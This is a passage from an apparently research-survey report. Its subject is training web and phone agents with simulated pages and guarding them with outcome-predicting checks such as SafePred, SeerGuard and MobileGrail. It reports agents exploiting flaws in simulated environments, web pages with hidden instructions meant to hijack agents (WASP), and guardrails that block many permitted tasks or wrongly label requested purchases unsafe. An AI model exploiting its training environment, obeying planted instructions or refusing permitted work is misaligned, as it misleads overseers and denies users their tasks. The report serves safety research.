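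This fixes a weakness of DynaWeb's method, which gives every action in a successful session the same credit. Agents trained with the extra penalty completed more τ²-Bench tasks than agents trained with ordinary GRPO, at both model sizes tested. But the agent with the predictable customer also had database-checked rewards and still got worse, so accurate rewards don't prevent an agent from exploiting the simulated part of its environment.

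Developers could run a limited version of this check with a web world model by examining the agent's actions instead of the simulated pages. The training software in *AdvSim2Real* already saves the last value the agent entered in each field and the last button it clicked. A program could compare these with the correct answers, which would catch wrong sums and values that only the simulator had filled in. The practice tasks would need verified answers, which they currently lack. The comparison also wouldn't show whether a real shop would have accepted the order.

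### Regular checks in an executed environment

The browser test is a useful defence if developers repeat it during training. They could run every new version of the agent on the same tasks in the simulator and in a browser, and investigate any growth in the share of runs that succeed only in the simulator. With 450 runs per version, a change of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance, even if every run were independent. The true margin is wider because each task appears three times and 50 of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight originals.

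The fall from 51.8% to 36.4% is much larger than that margin, but the rise of 0.8 points in the third round is well within it. In that round, the agent's simulated score rose by 2.2 points and its strict browser score by 0.9. A developer with both sets of results would have had little reason to run the third round, though it looked worthwhile from the simulated scores alone.

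## Generating rare high-stakes pages for practice

A browser test can reveal mistakes only in the situations it covers, and the 150 form tasks that Hashmi and colleagues used include no declined cards or deleted files. Recorded sessions rarely contain these either. A developer can instead use a simulator to generate them, because a model that writes pages can in principle write one that declines a payment as well as one that confirms it.

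A request for a rare page should give the page's cause. If a simulator declines one card in ten at random, the agent can practise responding to a refusal but can't learn to prevent one, because nothing on the earlier pages distinguished the cards that failed. If the account page shows that the card has expired, the agent can learn to check that page before paying.

| Situation | What the starting state needs | What must follow from the agent's action |
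|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bulk deletion | 23 messages on screen, 2,300 in the mailbox, and a "Select all" button that covers the mailbox | All 2,300 messages disappear |
| Transfer to a similar name | Two saved payees, Maria Alvarez and Maria Alvares | The money goes to the payee the agent selected |
| Declined card | An expired card and a valid one | The shop refuses the expired card, and no order appears in the history |
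| Misleading confirmation | A booking that the site has received but not completed | The page reads "Done", but the list of bookings stays empty |

### UI-Simulator: building a page in stages

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, describe UI-Simulator, which generates web and phone screens with GPT-4o-mini and no special training. For most actions, it prompts the model three times:

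1. The model describes the next page in a sentence, such as "a search results page for the keyword sneakers". It also notes anything later pages will need, such as the price of a purchase.
2. It drafts the page's contents in ordinary language, section by section.
3. It turns the draft into an accessibility tree and gives every element a position.

Fixed rules handle typing, scrolling, tabs and going back. Scrolling needs no prediction because every element has a position, so a program can show the agent only the elements at least partly inside the visible window. A developer could put the line "This also deletes 12 shared files" below the visible area, where only an agent that scrolls will find it.

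A developer could request a rare outcome in the one-sentence description, for example by replacing "an order confirmation page" with "the checkout page, with a message that the card was declined", and let the other two steps fill in the details. Wang and colleagues instead requested the most common tasks in their prompts and assumed that the user was always logged in.

UI-Simulator can also work from reference pages. It searches a small store of recorded transitions, with 1,647 for WebArena and 683 for the phone tasks in AndroidWorld. A keyword search finds similar sequences of actions, GPT-4o filters them by meaning, and a second keyword search also uses the current page. If the retrieved page fits the description, the model keeps its structure and changes only details such as product names.

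Reference pages make the simulation more realistic, but the simulator can also copy them instead of following the request. In one failure, the agent searched for "Byte Blaze" and the simulator returned the search results from the reference page. In the same way, a simulator asked for a refusal page could return a stored confirmation page.

### Guided rollouts and targeted tasks

The practice sessions begin without a user's instruction. A teacher agent, also GPT-4o-mini, proposes a small goal such as opening the account page, pursues it, then proposes another that follows from it, such as changing the address. At the end, the model writes an instruction that fits the whole session, and the teacher rewrites its reasoning to match. Without the small goals, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements, and the trained agent's success rate on WebArena fell from 6.4% to 1.7%.

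A developer could supply "delete a shared folder" as one of the goals, but would have to write the user's instruction in advance, because an instruction written afterwards could turn an accidental deletion into a requested one. The same could happen in WebWorld's training. The final filter keeps only actions that lead to meaningful changes on the page, so it might also discard a click that the site silently refused.

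An extension called UI-Simulator-Grow chooses which tasks to practise next. It measures how poorly the agent predicts the teacher's actions on each task, drops the easiest and hardest quarters, and writes variants of the rest, so "search running shoes" might become "search slippers". The prompt requires each variant to keep the same task type and procedure, so a variant of a successful payment is normally another successful payment. To practise handling refused payments, the agent would need variants that change the outcome instead of the product.

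The table gives the success rates of agents based on Llama-3-8B for WebArena and Qwen2.5-7B for AndroidWorld.

| Training | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| UI-Simulator without reference pages | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| UI-Simulator with reference pages | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| UI-Simulator-Grow with reference pages | 7.1% | 13.4% |
| OS-Genesis, using sessions from the test environments | 6.2% | 9.1% |

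Simulation clearly helped these weak agents, though the trained agents differed little on WebArena, where the gap between 6.3% and 7.1% is about seven of 812 tasks. Each simulated web session cost just two to five cents, but sessions averaged only 3.3 steps, which leaves little room for an agent to make a purchase and then discover a problem with it.

When Wang and colleagues collected sessions in the same way on WebArena's own sites, the trained agent completed only 4.3% of tasks. They explain that searches on those sites sometimes found nothing and some pages required a login, whereas the simulator could always supply a product or an account page. Part of the simulator's advantage may therefore come from leaving out failures. That helps teach basic navigation, but an agent also needs practice with missing products and refused access.

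### Qwen-AgentWorld: instructions that change the outcome

The Qwen team trained its world model to follow instructions about what should happen. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a computer has only 2 GB of free disk space. The instruction specifies that a large software package should download normally but fail to unpack with the error "No space left on device". The partial download should remain in the cache, and a disk check should then show the temporary folder as full. This is a good way to request rare events because it specifies both the error and what must remain true after the failure.

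In the tool-use experiments, the requested difficulties included results split across several pages and batch operations that partly failed. On MCPMark's file-management tasks, the agent's success rate stayed at 16.7% after ordinary simulated practice and rose to 30.0% after controlled practice. On MCPMark's tasks in Notion, a note-taking and database service, the rate rose from 25.0% to 32.1% after ordinary practice and to 42.9% after controlled practice. On the GitHub tasks, it stayed at 17.4% with either kind of practice.

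The file-management result is encouraging for practicing deletions, but it measures how many tasks the agent completed, not how often it deleted the wrong file. The experiments also controlled tool replies and search results rather than simulated web pages.

A simulator given hidden facts must not reveal them too early. In search sessions, Qwen-AgentWorld's reasoning includes a check that the invented results don't give away the answer. If one hidden fact is that 12 people use a folder, that number should appear when the agent opens the sharing settings, not on the first page.

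### How often the requested page appears

The second stage of training by Hashmi and colleagues gives some evidence of how well a web simulator follows such requests. A separate model, the adversary, could ask the simulator, WebWorld, to add one misleading notice to a page during each session. When the adversary was Kimi K3, which took no part in the training, the requested notice was visible in 72.3% to 80.9% of sessions, depending on which version of the agent was tested.

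With the adversaries trained alongside the agent, the exact requested text appeared in fewer than 0.5% of sessions. Those requests still lowered the untrained agent's judged success from 74.9% to 48.1%. WebWorld may have paraphrased the notices, so searching for exact text is a poor way to tell whether the simulator followed a request. The wording of a request probably matters a lot.

A looser check can miss more serious errors. During training, a notice counted as present if at least 60% of its words longer than two letters appeared on the page. By that rule, a page that said "Your card was accepted" would pass when the required notice was "Your card was declined", because three of the four words match. Developers should require exact matches for outcomes, names and amounts, and allow the rest of the wording to vary.

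Hashmi and colleagues report that WebWorld softened or dropped implausible requests, such as removing the whole site. This kept the notices close to what a real page might contain, but rare events can also look implausible. A simulator that favours ordinary pages could change "permanently deleted" to "moved to the bin", and the agent would learn that it can always recover a file. WebWorld also sometimes removed controls that the task needed. If a declined-card page has no way to enter another card, the agent can't practise the right response.

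Discarding the faulty pages helps, but it can leave an uneven mixture. Suppose a developer requests 500 pages showing declined cards and 500 showing partly completed deletions, and the simulator gets 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second right. After discarding, the agent practises on 450 declined cards and only 100 partial deletions. Developers therefore need to count the correct pages of each kind and request more where the simulator often fails.

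### Letting a program approve lasting changes

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) limit the language model to generating a complete practice website in advance, with pages, links, database records and tasks. The system then checks the website for faults, such as missing buttons, and repairs them. This raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 48.6% to 94.8%.

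While the agent practises, fixed rules carry out ordinary clicks. For an action with lasting effects, such as submitting an order, a language model proposes a change $\delta$ to the database. A program applies it only if it belongs to the permitted set:

$$\mathcal{U}_m(s,a) = \{\delta : \text{pre}_m(s,a)=1,\; \text{RW}(\delta) \subseteq R_m \cup W_m,\; b \oplus \delta \models \mathcal{D},\; \text{Inv}(s \oplus \delta)=1\}$$

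The conditions are, in order:

- the site allows action $a$ in the current state $s$;
- the change reads and writes only the fields listed for that action, $R_m$ and $W_m$;
- the updated database still fits its required format, $\mathcal{D}$;
- general rules, such as who may edit a record, still hold.

If any condition fails, the database stays as it was.

Without this validation, the share of updates that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and agents' success on unseen practice sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. This is good evidence that inconsistent records harm training, because the comparison removes only the validation. However, the agents were very small, with fewer than 10 million parameters.

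Validation can't catch every wrong change. If the agent buys two lamps and the model records one, the record may satisfy all four conditions. The reward has a weakness too:

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[C_t(s_{k+1})=1] + \alpha\big(\Psi_t(s_{k+1})-\Psi_t(s_k)\big) - \gamma\epsilon_k - \eta$$

The first two terms reward completing the task and making progress towards it, and $\eta$ is a small penalty for each step. Another penalty, $\gamma\epsilon_k$, applies whenever the program rejects a change, even if the agent acted correctly and the language model proposed something invalid. If correct clicks on "Delete" buttons were often penalized this way, the agent could learn to avoid those buttons.

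### A worked example: deleting a shared folder

Suppose Lena asks an agent to delete her "Client Reports" folder because she no longer needs it. The folder contains 48 files that twelve colleagues can edit, and one did so yesterday. Deleting the folder removes everyone's access and moves it to Lena's bin for 30 days, where only she can restore it. Lena also has a folder called "Client Reports 2026".

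The agent should behave as follows:

1. Open the folder's details and check how many files and people the deletion would affect.
2. Tell Lena about the 12 colleagues and yesterday's edit, and ask whether to delete the folder for everyone.
3. If she agrees, click "Delete", check the folder's name in the dialog, and confirm.
4. Check the file list and the bin, then tell her how long she has to restore the folder.

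The developer then writes branches for what could happen next.

| Branch | What the agent should do | What later pages must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lena agrees and the deletion works | Report the result and the 30-day limit | The folder gone from the file list, 48 files in the bin, no access for colleagues |
| Lena says no | Leave the folder alone | All files and permissions unchanged |
| The site refuses because company policy protects the folder | Report the refusal, and not try to delete the files one by one | All files and permissions unchanged |
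| The site times out after moving 31 files | Check both places and ask Lena before trying again | 31 files in the bin and 17 in the folder |
| The agent deletes "Client Reports 2026" by mistake | Restore it and tell Lena | The folder back in place, with both the deletion and the restoration in its activity log |

A text simulator can write hundreds of versions of the pages, Lena's replies and the error messages, but it is less reliable at keeping the facts consistent. For example, UI-Simulator's prompt lets the model write "None" for an action it predicts will have no long-range effect. Opening the sharing settings looks like such an action, so a later page could show a different number of colleagues.

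A small program that stores where each file is and who has access to it would solve this problem. The language model could still write each page using the stored facts.

| Part of the exercise | What a text simulator can supply | What an executed check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Page wording and Lena's replies | Many realistic versions | Little |
| File counts and permissions | Consistent values only if it carries them forward | Stored values that every page must match |
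| Which files moved | A description of the result | The location of each of the 48 files |
| Whether the agent asked first | A session that a judge model can read | A log showing whether Lena agreed before the agent confirmed |
| How the real service handles a timeout | A plausible guess | The actual result, from a test account on that service |

The log matters because the final state doesn't always show a mistake. If the agent deletes the folder before asking Lena, and she then agrees, the files end up the same as if it had asked first.

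### Excessive refusal and missing warnings

Agents often take actions in the wrong order. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in executed environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should act on one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

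Pairs like these also guard against excessive refusal. If the agent should leave 90% of the practice folders alone, an agent that never deletes anything scores 90%. That agent scores zero if an exercise counts only when both versions are handled correctly. In the second version of Lena's exercise, the folder could be private and the instruction to delete it unchanged, in which case the agent should go ahead without asking another question.

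There is little direct evidence on whether practising with rare pages makes agents too cautious. After Hashmi and colleagues trained their agent on misleading notices, its judged success rose from 54.3% to 57.5% on pages with such notices and from 79.3% to 81.3% on ordinary pages, all within the simulator. Part of the training used ordinary pages, which may have helped. But every task required the agent to submit a form, so training never rewarded it for refusing, and the results provide little evidence about an agent that also has to learn when to stop.

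Simulated warnings can also have effects that real ones don't. WebWorld sometimes responded to the submit button with a "Submission blocked" message after a misleading notice appeared. On a real site, a misleading notice in the page's text wouldn't normally stop the form from going through. An agent trained on such pages could learn to expect a warning to block a bad action.

Agents pick up habits that suit a simulator's particular design. The Qwen team's search agent, for example, learned to open more pages because the simulated summaries left out the full answer, and this habit was useful on real searches. But a habit of relying on a warning about shared files would be harmful on a service that doesn't show one.

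None of these studies trained an agent with simulated warnings and then tested it without them. Developers could run this test with Lena's exercise. They would train the agent on versions that warn about the 12 colleagues, then remove the warning and count how often the agent still opens the sharing settings before deleting the folder.

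## Predicting an action's outcome before carrying it out

A world model can also help an agent while it works on a real site. In what researchers call look-ahead, the model predicts what several possible clicks would do before each click, and the agent uses the predictions to choose one. Look-ahead suits purchases and deletions because an agent can compare "Place order" with "Edit cart" without clicking either. A guardrail, a separate check that allows or blocks an agent's actions, can use the same kind of prediction to stop a harmful click.

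A wrong prediction during training teaches the agent a bad habit, which developers may still catch. During look-ahead, the agent acts on the wrong prediction immediately, on a site where its actions have real consequences.

### Choosing between predicted results

Two systems from 2024 set the pattern: WMA, from Chae and colleagues, and WebDreamer, from Gu and colleagues. Both repeat four steps:

1. The agent proposes several actions for the current page.
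2. A world model describes what each action would change.
3. A scoring model rates how far each predicted result advances the user's task.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, then starts again from the real page that follows.

In symbols, WMA chooses

$$\hat{a}_t = \underset{a \in \{a^1, \dots, a^k\}}{\arg\max}\; V\big(I, o_t, a, \tilde{o}(a)\big)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $o_t$ is the current page, $\tilde{o}(a)$ is the predicted result of action $a$, and $V$ is the score.

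Chae and colleagues first tested how much perfect predictions would help. Using 100 WebArena instructions, they asked models to pick the right action from ten. Four models averaged 49% accuracy when they saw only the current page. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time under that condition, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page that each action would lead to.

Predicted results helped less. With look-ahead, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 12.8% to 16.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. GPT-4o-mini's rate on the shopping site rose only from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suspect that varied search results make shopping sites hard to predict.

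Some of the benefit comes from scoring several actions, even without predicting their results. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent completed 22.0% when the scoring model had predictions and 18.0% when it had only the page and the action, a difference of eight tasks. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on WebDreamer and also found that scoring without predictions brought only a small gain.

The table shows WebDreamer's success rates with different world models. VisualWebArena uses copied websites, and the other two tests use live ones.

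| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Look-ahead with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Look-ahead with the same model after training | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Look-ahead with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |

Tree search, which tries the actions on a copy of the site and resets it between them, did best but can't run on live sites. It was also the slowest, taking 786 seconds per task on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for an ordinary agent.

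Simulating two or three steps ahead helped WebDreamer less than simulating one. To go past the first predicted page, the model has to generate the agent's next action, and it tended to generate useful actions that the predicted page didn't offer. Every candidate action then seemed to lead to a good outcome, so the scores no longer distinguished between them.

Neither scoring method was designed to detect harm. WMA's scoring model learned from recorded tasks in which later steps counted as greater progress. WebDreamer gives 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for being on track and 0 for a wrong move, so opening the wrong menu and ordering the wrong lamp both score 0. It averages the scores from several simulations of the same action. If 19 of 20 simulations show the folders tidied successfully and one shows a folder permanently lost, the action still scores 0.95.

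### Smaller gains from look-ahead in 2026

Later tests of look-ahead have been less encouraging. When Xiao and colleagues used WebWorld for look-ahead, the largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, on MiniWob++. Training agents on WebWorld's simulated sessions had raised scores on that benchmark by 8 to 10 points. In November 2026, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* found that an agent with tutorials hardly benefited even from real screenshots of the next steps.

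*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. Phone agents are often so confident that they propose the same action repeatedly, which leaves a world model little to compare. If an agent gives one action a probability of 95%, three independent proposals will all be that action about 86% of the time. If that action is wrong, the world model can at best flag the error, because there is no better proposal to choose. Guan and colleagues' tests on Office software had the same limitation.

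Xu and colleagues found that predictions helped more when the agent received them before choosing an action. Proposing more actions also helped to some extent. In unfamiliar apps, text predictions were more reliable than predicted images.

All these tests measure how many tasks an agent completes. Look-ahead could help an agent avoid a serious mistake without increasing that number, so its use as a safety check needs separate tests.

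### SafePred: checking an action against written rules

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the current step would probably allow the upgrade.

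SafePred is meant to catch such delayed harm as well as immediate harm:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model, a general language model with a special prompt, predicts the immediate change on the screen. It also predicts whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
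4. The same model lists any rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

The long-term prediction in step 3 is a direct judgement. SafePred doesn't simulate the pages in between, because errors would build up.

Chen and colleagues tested it with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, which covers desktop tasks, and WASP, in which web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard, the closest comparison, checks actions against rules and gives feedback but doesn't predict results. "Followed the rules" is the share of tasks without a violation.

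| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt only | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred reduced violations and helped the agent finish more tasks, probably because the agent received advice whenever an action was blocked and could try again. Chen and colleagues took the rules for each test from the paper that introduced it, so the guardrail had rules for the kinds of violation being tested. An agent used for shopping would rarely have rules so well matched to the violations it might commit.

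On OS-Harm, average latency rose from 78.5 to 232.6 (presumably seconds per task). Prediction doesn't seem to be the main cause, since HarmonyGuard had a similar latency of 234.8.

### SeerGuard: stopping the task at the first unsafe step

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as a guardrail for phones. The 148,000 training examples include general safety judgements, phone actions with safety labels, and questions about what the next screen will show.

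SeerGuard first refuses openly malicious user instructions. Then, before each action, it uses the screenshot to predict the result in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. If it labels an action unsafe, SeerGuard ends the whole task, whereas SafePred prompts the agent for a different action.

The main test was MobileSafetyBench, with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. The published scores combine several outcomes with different weights, such as

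$$\text{RCS}_\alpha = \alpha \cdot \text{HC} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{LR}$$

where HC is the share of high-risk tasks completed and LR is the share of low-risk tasks refused. Because the scores appear for several values of $\alpha$, it is possible to solve for the separate rates. The table gives each rate without and then with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
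|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions but greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Screening the instruction contributed little. On its own, it lowered Qwen3-VL's harmful completions only to about 38%, while the action check alone lowered them to about 13%.

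The published figures imply that SeerGuard's model flagged 81 of the 102 unsafe recordings and 41 of the 102 safe ones in MobileRisk, a separate set.

Checking each action takes about 1.7 seconds, but the Qwen3-VL agent's average time per task fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes because refused tasks end early.

### Judging risk directly

Zheng and colleagues used their WebGuard labels to train guardrails that rate an action's risk without first predicting its outcome. The model receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the three risk levels, and outputs SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working from screenshots caught 14% to 22% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set. After training, it caught 83% to 90% on three test sets, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which its training data didn't cover. Zheng and colleagues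 consider the guardrails too unreliable for high-stakes use and point out that even 95% detection would miss one in 20 risky actions.

The guardrails also raised false alarms. One rated a "Checkout" button HIGH, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. Others rated ordinary steps in a passport application HIGH, although nothing happens until the applicant clicks "Submit". Zheng and colleagues suggest that better world models could help. For example, a guardrail that correctly predicted that "Checkout" would open an address form could let the agent continue.

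An accurate prediction can still come with a wrong safety judgment. In one example from SeerGuard's training data, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt, the agent clicks the checkout button, and the payment page opens. The example describes that result correctly but labels the click unsafe because of "unauthorized financial execution". A model trained on such examples would learn to block purchases that users requested, even when the click only opens the payment page.

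*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) addresses both parts of this problem without predicting the next screen. Its guardrail, which is small enough to run on a phone, keeps a short record of what the user has authorised, which instructions came from elsewhere, and what the agent has already done. It gives one answer on whether the proposed action itself breaks the rules and another on whether to block it.

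Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a phone number in a chat. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6, and clicks "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9. Selecting the wrong recipient isn't a violation because it doesn't move money, but the guardrail is allowed to block the agent from step 6 onward and must block "Confirm". "Send" is ambiguous because it could transfer the money or open a confirmation screen, so training allows an unsafe label there.

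Zhang and colleagues set up 32 apps whose stored data shows what each action did, and kept nine of them out of training. They tested the guardrail on 210 harmful sessions, 165 of them in those nine apps, and paired each session with one in which the user had authorised the same kind of operation. The 2-billion-parameter version stopped 76.2% of violations and interrupted 15.7% of the authorised sessions. The same model without this training stopped 64.5% and interrupted 75.7%.

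In an earlier stage of training, removing the record of what the user had authorised lowered the share of violations the guardrail stopped from 82.8% to 73.1% and raised the share of authorised sessions it interrupted from 20.5% to 31.9%. In 35 pairs of cases, the final action was the same but only one user had authorised it. The guardrail handled both cases correctly in 22 pairs with the record and in 7 without it. Predicting the next screen more accurately wouldn't help distinguish these cases, because the action has the same effect in both.

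With the MobileGrail guardrail running alongside a live agent on 110 tasks, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack as partly successful when the guardrail stops it midway. On a phone, a faster version takes a median of 4.7 seconds per check.

However, judging single actions well may not help much with whole tasks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails that judge actions from the current screen, without a world model. The best one classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, but only 50.0% of the actions from tasks with a hidden hazard. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, which also contains other sites that the agent should leave alone.

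On 45 full tasks of this kind, the guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15 and left safe completions at 28. It corrected one unsafe run and stopped another, but also stopped a run that had previously succeeded.

### Does the prediction itself add safety?

The studies tested these guardrails with different agents and on different tasks, so the scores can't show whether prediction helps. Comparisons within each study are better evidence, and so far they show a small benefit at most.

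SafePred's whole-task results look strong, but the system also gives advice and revises the agent's plan. When Chen and colleagues compared guardrails on single steps, SafePred's advantage nearly disappeared. It labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, with false alarms on 4.5% of safe steps. HarmonyGuard labelled 89.5% correctly with 5.2% false alarms, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a general safety model, labelled 89.4% correctly with only 2.5%.

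Chen and colleagues also tested SafePred with parts removed, using 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as changing file permissions or deleting slides. The full system followed the rules on all 44 tasks and succeeded on 11. Without long-term prediction, the agent followed the rules on 41 and succeeded on 10. The count of 11 comes from subtracting successes on the other tasks from the benchmark total, because the published table's 35% success rate for these 44 tasks repeats the full system's score for the whole benchmark.

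An improvement of three tasks is weak evidence. The agent with no guardrail already followed the rules on 41 of these 44 tasks, so there was little room to improve. With a simple safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules on all 44, but it completed only one. Removing the plan revisions added as many violations as removing the long-term prediction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed harms, and tests with more of them could show a larger benefit.

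Yu and colleagues never tested SeerGuard with only the prediction removed. They compared it with MobileWorld, a model built on the same Qwen3-VL base and trained to predict phone screens but not to judge safety. On MobileRisk, MobileWorld flagged about 52 of the 102 unsafe recordings and raised about 21 false alarms, while the base model without this training flagged about 65 and raised about 28. Learning to predict screens therefore didn't make the model better at detecting unsafe recordings, and most of SeerGuard's improvement probably came from its safety examples.

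A clearer test would have one guardrail judge the same commit steps three times: with no prediction, with its own prediction, and with the page that actually followed. If the real page barely helped, a better world model wouldn't help either. If the real page helped a lot but the prediction didn't, inaccurate predictions would be the problem. Chae and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o did part of this for choosing useful actions, but the guardrail studies described here haven't done it for detecting harmful ones.

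### Why most alarms would be false

Safety tests contain far more harmful actions than ordinary use does. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and a guardrail detects 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. In 1,000 actions:

- 10 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 9 and misses 1;
- 990 are harmless, and the guardrail blocks about 50.

Only about 15% of the blocks are correct. In general,

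$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. To make half the blocks correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one correct block.

False alarms also add up over a task. If they are independent, a 5% rate per step would interrupt about 64% of harmless 20-step tasks at least once. A system such as SeerGuard, which ends the task at the first unsafe label, would abandon most of these tasks. A system that prompts the user for approval would show more than six prompts for every harmful action it caught, and people who keep approving harmless actions may stop reading the prompts.

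SeerGuard's usefulness depends heavily on how common high-risk tasks are. With GPT-5.1, it lowered completion by 24 percentage points on high-risk tasks and 27 points on low-risk ones. That may be acceptable on a benchmark where 60% of tasks are high-risk. If only 1% were, 10,000 tasks would include 100 high-risk ones, and SeerGuard would prevent about 24 harmful completions and about 2,700 harmless ones. The benchmark's low-risk tasks may be more likely to trigger alarms than everyday tasks, so the number of harmless completions prevented could be lower in practice.

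Checking fewer actions can reduce false alarms. Suppose simple rules pick out 50 of the 1,000 actions as possible commit steps, including all 10 harmful ones. With the same error rates, the guardrail would block 9 harmful actions and 2 harmless ones. The 40 harmless actions in this group would be harder to judge, since they include purchases and deletions that the user wants. But even if the guardrail wrongly blocked 20% of them, it would raise 8 false alarms instead of 50. The rules have to be broad, because the guardrail never checks any harmful action they miss.

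### When a harmless prediction is wrong

Suppose the "Remove" button in a photo app permanently deletes a photo from all the user's devices. In most apps, that button takes the photo out of an album but leaves it in the library. A world model trained on "Remove" clicks that were harmless 98% of the time predicts that the photo will stay in the library, so a guardrail that relies on this prediction allows the click.

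The model's predictions for this kind of button are 98% accurate, but the guardrail catches none of the destructive clicks. A guardrail without a world model might have stopped the agent because the word "Remove" sounds risky. In that case, adding the prediction would make the guardrail approve a destructive click it would otherwise have blocked.

The agent is also likely to make the same mistake as the world model, because both are usually language models that learned from similar text. If the agent wrongly expects "Remove" to be harmless, the world model will probably predict the same and fail to catch the error. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guardrails to recognise.

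Such misunderstandings are common among prediction errors. Of the 50 wrong predictions that Chae and colleagues examined, 26% showed a lack of knowledge about how part of a page worked, and another 42% included things that shouldn't have been there.

A safety check should therefore ask for the worst plausible outcome as well as the most likely one. If $p$ is the chance of harm, $L$ is the loss and $c$ is the cost of asking the user, the agent should ask when

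$$pL > c$$

Suppose replacing the photos would take the user 10 hours and answering the agent's question would take one minute. At a 2% chance of deletion, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. But the chance of deletion is hard to estimate. Even 100 harmless clicks on "Remove" in the training data would be consistent with a true deletion rate of about 3%, so a lack of recorded harm isn't enough reason to skip the question.

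Asking the user before acting works best when they can do more than say yes or no. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the user can approve the action, revise it, or reject it so that the agent looks for a safer one. The agent should take the file name, amount and recipient in its question from the real page, because the predicted page may be wrong and the user could approve a $48 order but be charged $96.

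An agent can rely on undo instead of asking the user if it has made recovery possible in advance, for example by copying the photos to another folder and checking that the copies open. Undo doesn't work for a payment or a message that someone has already read. A delay can help in some of these cases. Holding an email for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it, but only if they know it is waiting. Many shops and banks don't offer a delay, so the agent would have to ask before pressing a final "Pay" button.

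These fallbacks shouldn't depend entirely on the world model. If the model predicts harm, the agent has good reason to ask a question it would otherwise skip, but it has less reason to skip a question the rules require just because the model predicts that the action is safe. For the "Checkout" button, the agent could ask on its first visit to a shop, then observe that the click only opens an address form. On the next visit, it could skip the question as long as the page hasn't changed and the shop hasn't turned on one-click ordering.
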